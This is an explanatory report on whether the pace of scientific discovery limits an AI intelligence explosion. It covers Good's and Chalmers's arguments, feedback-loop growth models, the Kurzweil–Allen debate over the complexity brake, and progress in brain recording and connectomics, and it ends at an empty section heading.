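# Whether the pace of scientific discovery limits how fast an intelligence explosion could occur

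## What an intelligence explosion is and how slow discovery could limit it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence caused by AI systems doing the research themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as compressing years of advances into months or less, and this report uses the term in that sense. The idea is about sixty years old. A long-standing objection is that good ideas get scarcer and experiments cannot be rushed, so even very able machines could not speed up research that much. Until recently, neither side had much to measure. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and parts of the dispute can now be tested with data.

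### Good's argument and its missing premise

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its name. In an early version, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, then for slightly more money a baby Newton, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. An "explosive development in science" would follow, by which Good meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen. His guess for the date was 1978. The objection from slow discovery appeared on the same pages. An editor of the volume added a note in brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway on them. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

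The version that later writers cite comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the central passage in Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, and it ends with the claim that such a machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". Written out, the argument has four steps:

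1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on without any obvious stopping point.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good's passage only implies the fourth step, in which the process repeats. Repetition alone is not enough for an explosion. Each new machine is a better designer, but it also faces a harder design problem because its predecessors have already made the easier improvements. Each improvement must therefore increase design ability enough to make the next one possible.

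Chalmers calls this hidden premise the proportionality thesis. It is the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it is true and every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence doubles in a little over seven generations and passes a hundred times its starting level at the forty-ninth. In Chalmers's example of failure, a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These gains total only about 21 percent, even when compounded forever. There is then no intelligence explosion, even though every machine in the series designs a machine better than itself, as Good said it would.

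Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that small differences in ability can make large differences in what a designer produces. His example is Alan Turing, whose mind was not so very different from an average one but led to the computer. The example is weaker than it looks because it compares two designers facing the same problem at the same time, whereas the premise is about whether the problem gets harder faster than the designers get better.

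The four steps also contain no dates. Chalmers bases his case for speed on a separate assumption, that the machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain, and he uses "soon after" to mean within decades. In a more dramatic version, which he takes from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, machines design their own processors. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so that all the doublings together take four years. This schedule holds only if every part of the design cycle speeds up along with the processor. A cycle that includes a month-long experiment cannot take less than a month, however fast the machine thinks.

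### The feedback loop

Modern accounts describe a growing workforce rather than the single brilliant machine Good described. In Chan and colleagues' account, AI systems that can do AI research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems, one such company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers from the start.

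This loop does not require machines as broadly capable as those in Good's first step. They have to be good at AI research, but they need not surpass people at anything else. Chalmers argues that if better programmers can build still better programmers, programming ability could explode by itself, and other abilities would improve only to the extent that they correlate with it. An explosion could therefore begin before machines outdo people at everything, and it could also stay confined to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which AI gets better and better at improving algorithms without a similar acceleration in the wider economy.

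Feedback loops are common in technology, and most have not led to explosions. Better chips run better chip-design software, for instance, but people still do much of the design work. Even a loop with no people in it may fail to accelerate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, show why with a small example. Suppose 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. Input then grows by two units, or 1 percent. Once input has reached 400, growth of 1 percent takes four new units, so output must have reached 40 to keep the growth rate constant. Growth rises to 1.25 percent if output has reached 50, and falls to 0.75 percent if it has reached only 30.

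The key quantity is the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles once, which economists write as r. Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows if it is below one. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. Much of the argument about slow discovery depends on which grows faster, because research getting harder does not by itself show that progress will slow.

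### Exponential growth and faster

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals. Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and slower if each takes longer. The first three rows below are invented to show the difference. The last row gives approximate figures for world population between the years 0 and 2000, from Davidson and colleagues.

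| Kind of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential (months) | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 | 98.5 |
| Exponential (months) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Faster than exponential (months) | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 36.6 |
| World population (years) | 1,100 | 660 | 140 | 60 | 40 | 2,000 |

In the third row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If that continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months. This is called singular growth, meaning that the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this in reality. Some limit slows growth first, and the steep part of the curve turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve. Population has already begun to follow this pattern, with growth slowing since the late 1960s.

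Growth can accelerate and still be slow. For most of two thousand years, the human population grew faster than exponentially, but so slowly that hardly anyone alive at the time could have noticed. Conversely, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) says that an explosion need not keep accelerating, because replacing human researchers with AI might make progress much faster in one jump, after which the new pace would hold. With a tenfold jump, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

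### The software route and the hardware route

AI systems improve when people find better software or get more and better chips. Software here covers algorithms, training data, code and research methods. A software intelligence explosion would come from software improvements alone, with the stock of computing hardware roughly fixed. It gets the most attention because its feedback loop is the fastest. A company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while new hardware has to be manufactured.

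Davidson and colleagues split the hardware side in two. In one loop AI designs better chips, and in the other AI and robots build more of them. Their estimates of the delays differ a good deal:

- Training a new leading model takes about three months, though smaller improvements to an existing model take much less.
- A new chip technology takes many months to reach the factories and then to produce a useful stock of chips.
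- A new chip factory takes years to build.

An argument against the software route can therefore succeed without ruling out the others. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50 percent chance of being strong enough to accelerate by itself. Adding chip design raises that to about 75 percent, and adding chip production raises it to about 90 percent. These are rough judgements from early 2025 that leave aside human obstacles such as regulation, and their order matters more than the exact figures. The more likely routes are also slower, so someone who thinks software will run out of easy improvements still has reason to expect an explosion, though a later and more gradual one.

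### Competing definitions

Authors who seem to disagree about whether an explosion is possible are sometimes talking about different events. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) collects several decades of definitions, and their thresholds vary widely. One group of definitions requires several years of AI progress to happen within one year. The economist William Nordhaus put a "singularity" at the point where growth of the whole economy passes 20 percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. A hundredfold speed-up that later levelled off would not meet their definition, although it would meet almost any other.

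People use "recursive self-improvement" even less consistently. In July 2026, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, categorised its uses. Some people apply the phrase to any feedback from AI to AI research, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to systems that improve themselves with full autonomy. Ord uses it in the widest sense and includes gains that quickly fizzle out. People who agree on the facts can therefore say that recursive self-improvement began years ago, if they use the widest sense, or that it has not begun, if they use the strictest. The METR researchers stopped using the phrase as a technical term for this reason, and it appears below only where an author's argument depends on it.

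The more useful term is self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, hardware or any other outside input. Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for a software intelligence explosion. The one-off jump that Davidson and colleagues describe would not involve it, but a large enough jump would still produce years of progress in months.

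### Three ways in which discovery could be a limit

"Science is too slow for an intelligence explosion" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The strongest version of the claim is that slow discovery prevents an explosion altogether. This requires either that improvements get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them, or that some input AI cannot replace limits the loop. The main evidence is that research productivity, the rate of progress in a field divided by the effort spent on it, has fallen in fields from agriculture to computer hardware. A related argument is that science has fed its own results back into research for centuries without exploding. Shortages of computing power for experiments, or tasks that only people can do, could also keep the loop too weak to accelerate. All of these have to be strong enough to push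 r below one early. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below one eventually, because computation has physical limits.

A weaker claim is that slow discovery lowers the speed of an explosion, or its ceiling. Research steps that must happen in sequence, long training runs, and physical experiments in chip-making all limit speed. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could raise effective compute (raw computing power multiplied by how well the software uses it) by about 13 factors of ten before reaching physical limits, with about six more from chip technology and five from chip production. If that is even roughly right, an explosion could stop well short of the ceiling and still be enormous. Speed matters more than the ceiling in deciding whether progress counts as an explosion. With enough delay in each cycle of the loop, progress would accelerate but never compress years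 of advances into months, and the weaker claim would become the stronger one. Slow experiments in biology are a separate matter, because they could delay new medicines without slowing AI research.

The remaining possibility is that slow discovery only delays the start. Good accepted a version of this in 1965. He wrote that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, but that machines would design the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. If he was right about the first machine, slow progress in brain science would postpone the explosion but have little effect on its speed once it began. His forecasts of 1978 and 2000, theatter of which Chalmers reports from the 1965 paper, both failed. These failures are evidence about when the loop might begin, but almost none about how fast it would then run.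 The best-known argument about the start comes from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, who held that a natural system such as the brain gets harder to understand the more people learn about it. They called this the complexity brake.

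## The argument that understanding the brain grows harder as science advances

Allen and Greaves used the complexity brake to argue against Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who had forecast a "singularity" for about 2045. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) uses "singularity" to mean technological change so fast and profound that it ruptures human history. This idea overlaps with an intelligence explosion but is broader. Kurzweil expects machine scientists to redesign their own minds and think ever faster, but his singularity also includes people merging with their machines, and he says that growth rates stay finite throughout. He derived his date from trends in computing hardware, without estimating how quickly those machine scientists could make discoveries.

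### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law is a generalisation about history. He argues that each stage of evolution produces better tools for the next stage, so progress speeds up exponentially, and that technology continues what biology began. A single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and levels off as it nears its limits. Engineers then move to another method, and growth carries on. Kurzweil thinks people overlook the pattern because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. In 2001 he estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and he forecast about 20,000 years of progress, at the pace of 2001, for the twenty-first century. (Ten doublings in a century give a little under 15,000 years. The rest comes from his assumption that the doublings themselves get quicker.)

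Kurzweil's best data concern computers. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy on 49 machines, starting with the calculators of the 1890 US census. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. The trend continued through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

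He also offers a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Then, with C₁ and C₂ as constants and t as time:

V = C₁W

W = C₂ ∫ V dt

In Kurzweil's model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions produce ordinary exponential growth. To make the growth rate itself rise, Kurzweil makes knowledge accumulate in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending on computers, which he assumes grows exponentially regardless of the other two.

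These equations assume that each unit of computation yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know, so discovery never gets harder. In this model r is exactly one, the borderline between speeding up and slowing down. All the acceleration comes from growing expenditure, an outside input, so it is not self-sustaining. Kurzweil calls the link between V and W conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. That may be so, but it concerns how useful a discovery is, and his critics mostly question how easily the next one can be made.

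Kurzweil's curve, fitted to the twentieth-century data, reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 around 2023. He estimates that one human brain performs this many, with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second in each connection. On the same curve, $1,000 buys the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049.

### How Kurzweil gets to 2045

The date of 2045 comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. In AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a research group that studies AI forecasts reconstructs the calculation:

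1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing.
3. Each year's new hardware will then have at least 10²⁶ computations per second, roughly the capacity of all those brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, so a year's new hardware will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
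5. An expansion of that size counts as a singularity, whereas the one in the early 2030s is not yet profound enough.

AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion times humanity's output, when a year's output equal to the whole of humanity's might already be very disruptive. The choice of threshold affects Kurzweil's date more than his brain estimates do. Kurzweil notes that an error of several factors of ten in those estimates shifts his dates by only a few years, because the curve is so steep, but lowering the threshold from a billion to one brings the singularity forward by more than a decade. He has nevertheless kept to his date, and the publisher's description of one of his later books still gives 2045.

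The calculation does not include software. Kurzweil agrees elsewhere in the book that hardware is not enough and that understanding "the software of intelligence" is even more critical. He expects that understanding to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means working out its methods from its structure. He writes that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of scanning data both double every year, and that working models soon follow the data. He therefore expected computers to pass for human in conversation by 2029. AI Impacts points out that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would be ready in time.

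### Allen and Greaves's reply

Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, accept that a singularity might happen one day. They think it will be a very long time coming, because the software needs a science that does not yet exist. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays the argument out in premises, which come to roughly this:

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware.
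2. There are three ways to get that software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build an equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists will not understand the brain well enough by 2045, because such understanding does not grow exponentially and the complexity brake slows it down.
4. Engineers will not be able to duplicate a brain by 2045, because even a good scan is of little use to people who do not know how the parts behave.
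5. AI researchers will not build an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because their field is far from the goal and faces the same brake.

The case against an exponential schedule comes from the history of science. Allen and Greaves describe long periods of laboratory work with occasional, unpredictable flashes of insight. Sometimes a new theory makes researchers reconsider what they thought they had settled. AI Impacts lists the examples from neuroscience: the discoveries that repeated use strengthens connections between neurons for a long time, that the cortex is organised in columns, and that adult brains can rewire themselves. Kurzweil's curve for computers is very smooth by comparison. But progress can be irregular and still be fast on average, and the individual inventions behind his curve were irregular too.

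The brake is the claim that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to extend their theories in more complicated ways. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves, who write that a closer look at the brain reveals more variation among neurons. Part of the brake is what economists call a fishing-out effect, in which later ideas take more effort to find than earlier ones. The brake is worse than fishing-out alone because each finding also reveals more that a full account would have to explain.

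Allen and Greaves do not quantify any of this. As AI Impacts says, knowing that progress is slow and that there is far to go is not enough to predict whether a field will reach a given point by a given date. To make such a prediction, Allen and Greaves would need to measure how fast brain science is moving and how much of it the software requires, and compare the growing difficulty with the growth in research effort.

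Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes an analogy from bird flight that illustrates the premise about duplication. To simulate a bird flying in different conditions, a programmer would need to know how the bird's parts work together, which even a complete diagram of its anatomy would not show. A complete map of the brain's neurons would likewise not show how they work together.

### Kurzweil's defence

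Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen and Greaves had borrowed the title of his 2005 book but cited only his 2001 essay, and so had missed the arguments he wrote the book to make.

Kurzweil conceded that the law is not a law of physics in the ordinary sense but compared it to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, yet the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. When Allen and Greaves remarked that such laws work until they don't, he replied that this is true of a single technology, such as the vacuum tube, but that pressure to find a successor grows as each one nears its end. The comparison with a gas makes his evidence look stronger than it is. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the average of an enormous number of random movements, while Kurzweil has only a handful of successive computing technologies,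 which are evidence about computers and do not show that neuroscience follows the same curve.

His main argument concerned the amount of design in the brain. It goes step by step:

- The human genome has three billion base pairs, each of which carries two bits, so it contains about 800 million bytes.
- Much of it is repetition, and compression brings it down to tens of millions of bytes.
- The design of the brain is in the genome, so the brain cannot contain more design information than that.
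- If every circuit in the brain were a separate piece of design, describing them would take hundreds of trillions of bytes.
- Most of the brain's structure must therefore be repetition.

A rough calculation supports the figure of hundreds of trillions of bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, or just under five bytes, so the whole wiring diagram takes nearly 500 trillion bytes. Kurzweil's figure for the compressed genome varies. His 2001 essay gives about 100 million bytes, while an extract from his 2005 book in *Responses to contrarianism in AI* gives 30 to 100 million. He later gave Big Think a figure of 25 million bytes for the design of the brain. These differences don't affect the argument, because even the largest figure is millions of times too small to hold the wiring diagram.

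Kurzweil finds the repetition mainly in the cortex, which he says has about a billion pattern-recognising units, and in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that repeats its arrangement of neurons billions of times. He says chemical controls on the genes add little design information. Experience adds a great deal, but an AI system can learn from experience too. The blogger Al Fin (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, sided mostly with Allen and warned against confusing the cerebellum with the cerebrum, which contains the cortex and is far more complex. The warning is fair, because a theory that covers the most repetitive part of the brain may cover little of what makes people intelligent.

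The last part of Kurzweil's defence concerned scanning. He said researchers would study each type of neuron in detail, then find out how the larger modules connect, and then use the methods they discovered to guide AI. He denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. In 2001 he had described an example, Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which had five parallel pathways and could locate and identify sounds. Kurzweil also recalled that critics of the Human Genome Project had expected it to take thousands of years at the early pace, but that it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

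That precedent shows how quickly a measurement can speed up, but Allen and Greaves were talking about understanding. Biologists who had the whole genome still could not explain how it builds a brain. A scanner with twice the resolution produces more data, but Kurzweil's evidence that theories keep pace with the data consists of models of particular brain regions. His most detailed case is hearing.

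### Myers's objection to the genome argument

A year before Allen and Greaves wrote, the developmental biologist PZ Myers attacked the genome argument in a post that Gizmodo republished. Press reports said that Kurzweil had used the size of the genome to estimate that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain, and that the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed with him. Myers answered that the genome contains molecular tools and the switches that control them, not a design for a brain, and that the brain takes shape during development as vast numbers of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) argued that the amount of information in a seed does not limit the complexity of the process it sets off. He added that Kurzweil had no reason to name a date for reverse engineering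 the brain, beyond a vague faith in exponential growth.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that the two men agree that reverse engineering the brain requires examining the brain. They still disagree about whether the genome tells us how complex the brain is. Kurzweil thinks it does, because it limits the amount of design even though the finished organ is far more intricate. He had made the same argument in Edge's *One Half an Argument* (2001), where he described the genome as specifying processes that start with randomness and then organise themselves. He estimated that the data on the brain's connections alone came to a million times the information in the genome.

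Kurzweil and Myers are each partly right, as a simple example shows. A program a few lines long can print the digits of pi for as long as the computer keeps running. In one sense the digits contain no more information than the program, because the program describes them completely. But someone who saw only the digits, and had never heard of circles, might spend a lifetime without finding the program. Kurzweil's limit applies to the length of the shortest description of a newborn brain. Strictly, he should also count the machinery of the fertilised egg and the laws of chemistry, which turn the genome into cells. Those laws are short to write down but take a lot of computation to simulate. Myers is right that a short description can start a process that nobody knows how to follow.

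The complexity brake depends more on how long it takes to find a description of the brain's design than on how long that description is. Neuroscientists could take twenty years or two hundred to work out a design of 25 million bytes, so the genome argument doesn't support any particular date. It does refute the idea that every circuit in the brain is a separate invention that scientists would have to study separately, which removes one reason to expect the work to go on almost forever.

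### Copying a brain without understanding it

Several of Allen and Greaves's critics attacked the assumption that understanding has to come first. In *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) responded to the neuroscientist David Linden, who had argued that understanding of the brain grows only linearly. Cannon accepted Linden's estimate but thought it might not matter, because engineers might be able to scan the brain's processes in enough detail to reproduce them in a computer before anyone understood them. Three months later, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) made the same argument in reply to Allen, saying that scanning already lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

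Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains a more careful version. He wrote that engineers copying a particular person's brain would have to understand local processes, such as how a neuron responds to its inputs, but not necessarily how the higher levels produce thought. He cited an experiment in San Diego in which researchers wired electronic neurons into a network with neurons from spiny lobsters. The mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as an all-biological one, which suggested that the mathematical model of those neurons was reasonably accurate.

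This reply greatly reduces the amount of science required. A theory of how neurons behave is smaller than a theory of cognition, and researchers can test it one type of cell at a time, as the San Diego group did. But copying a brain would still require some new science, so the bird analogy has some force. Kurzweil's most accessible method was to freeze a brain, slice it thinly and record every connection and chemical concentration. This would produce an accurate anatomical diagram of the brain at one moment, but it would not show how the connections strengthen, weaken and grow. Researchers would still have to discover the rules for those changes and learn which details a simulation could safely omit. Neuroscientists may also keep finding new details that matter, in which case the brake would slow the copying as well.

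A successful copy of a brain would still be very useful. Its makers would not know how to improve its design, but they could run it faster or make more copies, and those copies could work as researchers without understanding their own brains.

### Whether AI has to resemble the brain

Allen and Greaves considered building intelligence from scratch, but they wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Their argument depends most on this premise, which is also its weakest. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a 2011 discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, an early commenter thought they focused too much on replicating human intelligence as a prerequisite. Kurzweil remarked in his reply to the essay that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the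 brain performs similar functions. He wanted brain science because it could speed AI up, and on that view slow progress in neuroscience would give AI less help but would not stop it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, develops this point in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, using birds as Allen and Greaves did. He argues that the brain's complexity and mystery are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. Evolution typically produces complex, mysterious and efficient things even where a simple, inefficient design would work almost as well for human purposes. Aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings, and their inventors did not have to simulate a bird. So the bird analogy supports the claim that simulating an animal requires detailed knowledge of it, but we can infer little from it about building a machine that does the same job.

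Aircraft designers still had to learn about lift, drag and control, and some of that knowledge was hard to get. Their example shows that engineers can do without an understanding of the natural system, but not that they can do without discoveries. Whatever AI borrowed from neuroscience, the systems that now write most of the code at leading AI companies arrived without a finished science of cognition. In 2011 Allen and Greaves illustrated the brittleness of AI with its failure to infer that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance, an inference that current language models make easily.

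Allen and Greaves's claim that AI research has its own complexity brake survives. It does not depend on the brain, and it would apply to automated researchers as well as human ones, so it bears on how fast an explosion could run as well as when it could start. If the claim is true, each further gain in AI should take more research effort than the last. But that would not settle how fast an explosion could run. Computer chips, which Allen and Greaves contrasted with brain science, improved at a steady exponential rate for decades while the research effort behind each doubling rose steeply.

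## How fast brain science has moved and whether AI depended on it

Allen and Greaves did not quantify the pace of brain science, but the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording had done so earlier the same year. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, describes how they used 56 studies from about five decades to plot the largest number of neurons recorded at once. The number doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, physiologists would be recording about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. That projection was correct, as laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles carrying thousands of electrodes.

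Newer estimates show faster growth. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) fits the records since 1990 and finds a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for optical imaging. Stevenson has lowered his estimate for electrodes to six years. In the most common kind of imaging, researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when they are active, then film them through a microscope. This now captures about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but it does not pick out individual electrical pulses, or spikes, with which most neurons signal. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that, as a result, "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this difference by multiplying the number of neurons by how often the instrument samples them.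 On that measure, recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008, which works out to a doubling every two and a half years.

Kurzweil had written that brain-scanning data doubled every year. The data do grow exponentially but, on these measures, more slowly than he claimed. Over 15 years, yearly doubling multiplies a quantity by more than 30,000, while a doubling time of 1.6 years multiplies it by about 660 and one of 7.4 years by about four. Going from recording a million neurons to recording all 86 billion in a human brain would take a little over 16 more doublings, or about 26 years at the 1.6-year doubling time for imaging. Physical limits will probably slow this growth before then, because light does not travel far through brain tissue and electrodes push tissue aside.

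### Wiring maps

A wiring map, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and follow each neuron from slice to slice. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. The first map, of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years because researchers traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens.

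| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses (connections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 300 | roughly 10,000 |
| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | 3,000 | roughly 500,000 |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | 124 million |

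The FlyWire project mapped the female fly's brain, as Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote that it was no use asking for, for example, the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project came fairly close to that with its mouse map, which Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The researchers filmed the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 sections and spent six months photographing them. People have so far corrected the tracing of only some of the neurons.

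A map of the male fly brain followed in September 2026. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the result the largest brain map to date. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a draft map of a whole vertebrate brain, from a six-day-old zebrafish with about 140,000 neurons. Researchers recorded the fish's brain activity before they mapped its brain. Correcting the draft will take about 35 person-years. Laboratories that want early access must agree not to submit papers before December 2027, so most of the findings are still to come.

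Mapping has also become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so at $100 each its brain would cost $7 billion. That fits an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing (reported by Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*). *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human brain down to roughly $100 billion. That would require a hundredfold fall in about five years, when the last 165-fold fall took almost four decades. The projection depends on AI taking over most of the correction.

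### Why more data did not bring understanding at the same rate

None of these figures measures understanding. Kording (2011) predicted in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* that better techniques would eventually shift the bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it. Six years later, he helped design an experiment on interpreting data.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early Apple and Atari computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check the answers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour. They had the full wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.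 Then they tried several standard analyses:

- They removed transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to the brain. Nearly half of the removals stopped all three games and nearly half had no effect. A few stopped only one game.
- They looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, in the way that neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. They found some, although those transistors do not control brightness in any direct way.
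- They averaged the activity over regions of the chip and found rhythms similar to those in recordings of brains.

The first result shows how such methods can mislead. The transistors needed only for *Donkey Kong* carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that this game happens to depend on and the others don't. A researcher who didn't know this could naturally conclude that the transistors have something to do with *Donkey Kong* itself. The analyses found real patterns in the data, but they did not reveal how the chip fetches instructions, stores numbers and combines them, which is what an engineer would consider an explanation of it.

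A chip is a poor model of a brain in some ways. It has only a few kinds of parts and usually fails if one breaks, whereas brains have many kinds of cells and tolerate a lot of damage, so removing parts may be more informative in a brain. The experiment also could not rule out that better methods would work, but it does refute the idea that complete data would be enough with the methods neuroscientists then had. Kurzweil relied on something close to that idea when he expected working models to follow soon after the scans.

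### The worm after forty years

*C. elegans* is a fairer test because it is an animal. Its wiring has been public since 1986 and it has only 300 neurons, yet nobody has a faithful computer model of it. The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its simulated worm can crawl but cannot yet find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn. The modellers had to take many of the electrical properties of the worm's cells from other species, because researchers had measured only a few in the worm itself. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, reproduces basic sensing and a realistic zigzag crawl. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks can predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead.

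Part of the trouble is that the wiring diagram leaves out a lot of the signalling. In 2023 Randi and colleagues switched on individual neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not go where the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from the synapses. Other researchers have identified 461 pairings between these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and the receptors that detect them. This is very like the complexity brake, because biologists finished mapping the wiring of a tiny nervous system and then found a second, chemical network alongside it.

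But progress on the worm may also have been slow because few people have worked on it and their tools were poor. Biologists could not switch the worm's neurons on with light until 2005, and even now the best recordings cover about half of its nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A field that small could be slow even if the problem were not getting harder, so we can't use the worm's history to judge how much rising difficulty slows research.

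### What whole brain emulation would require

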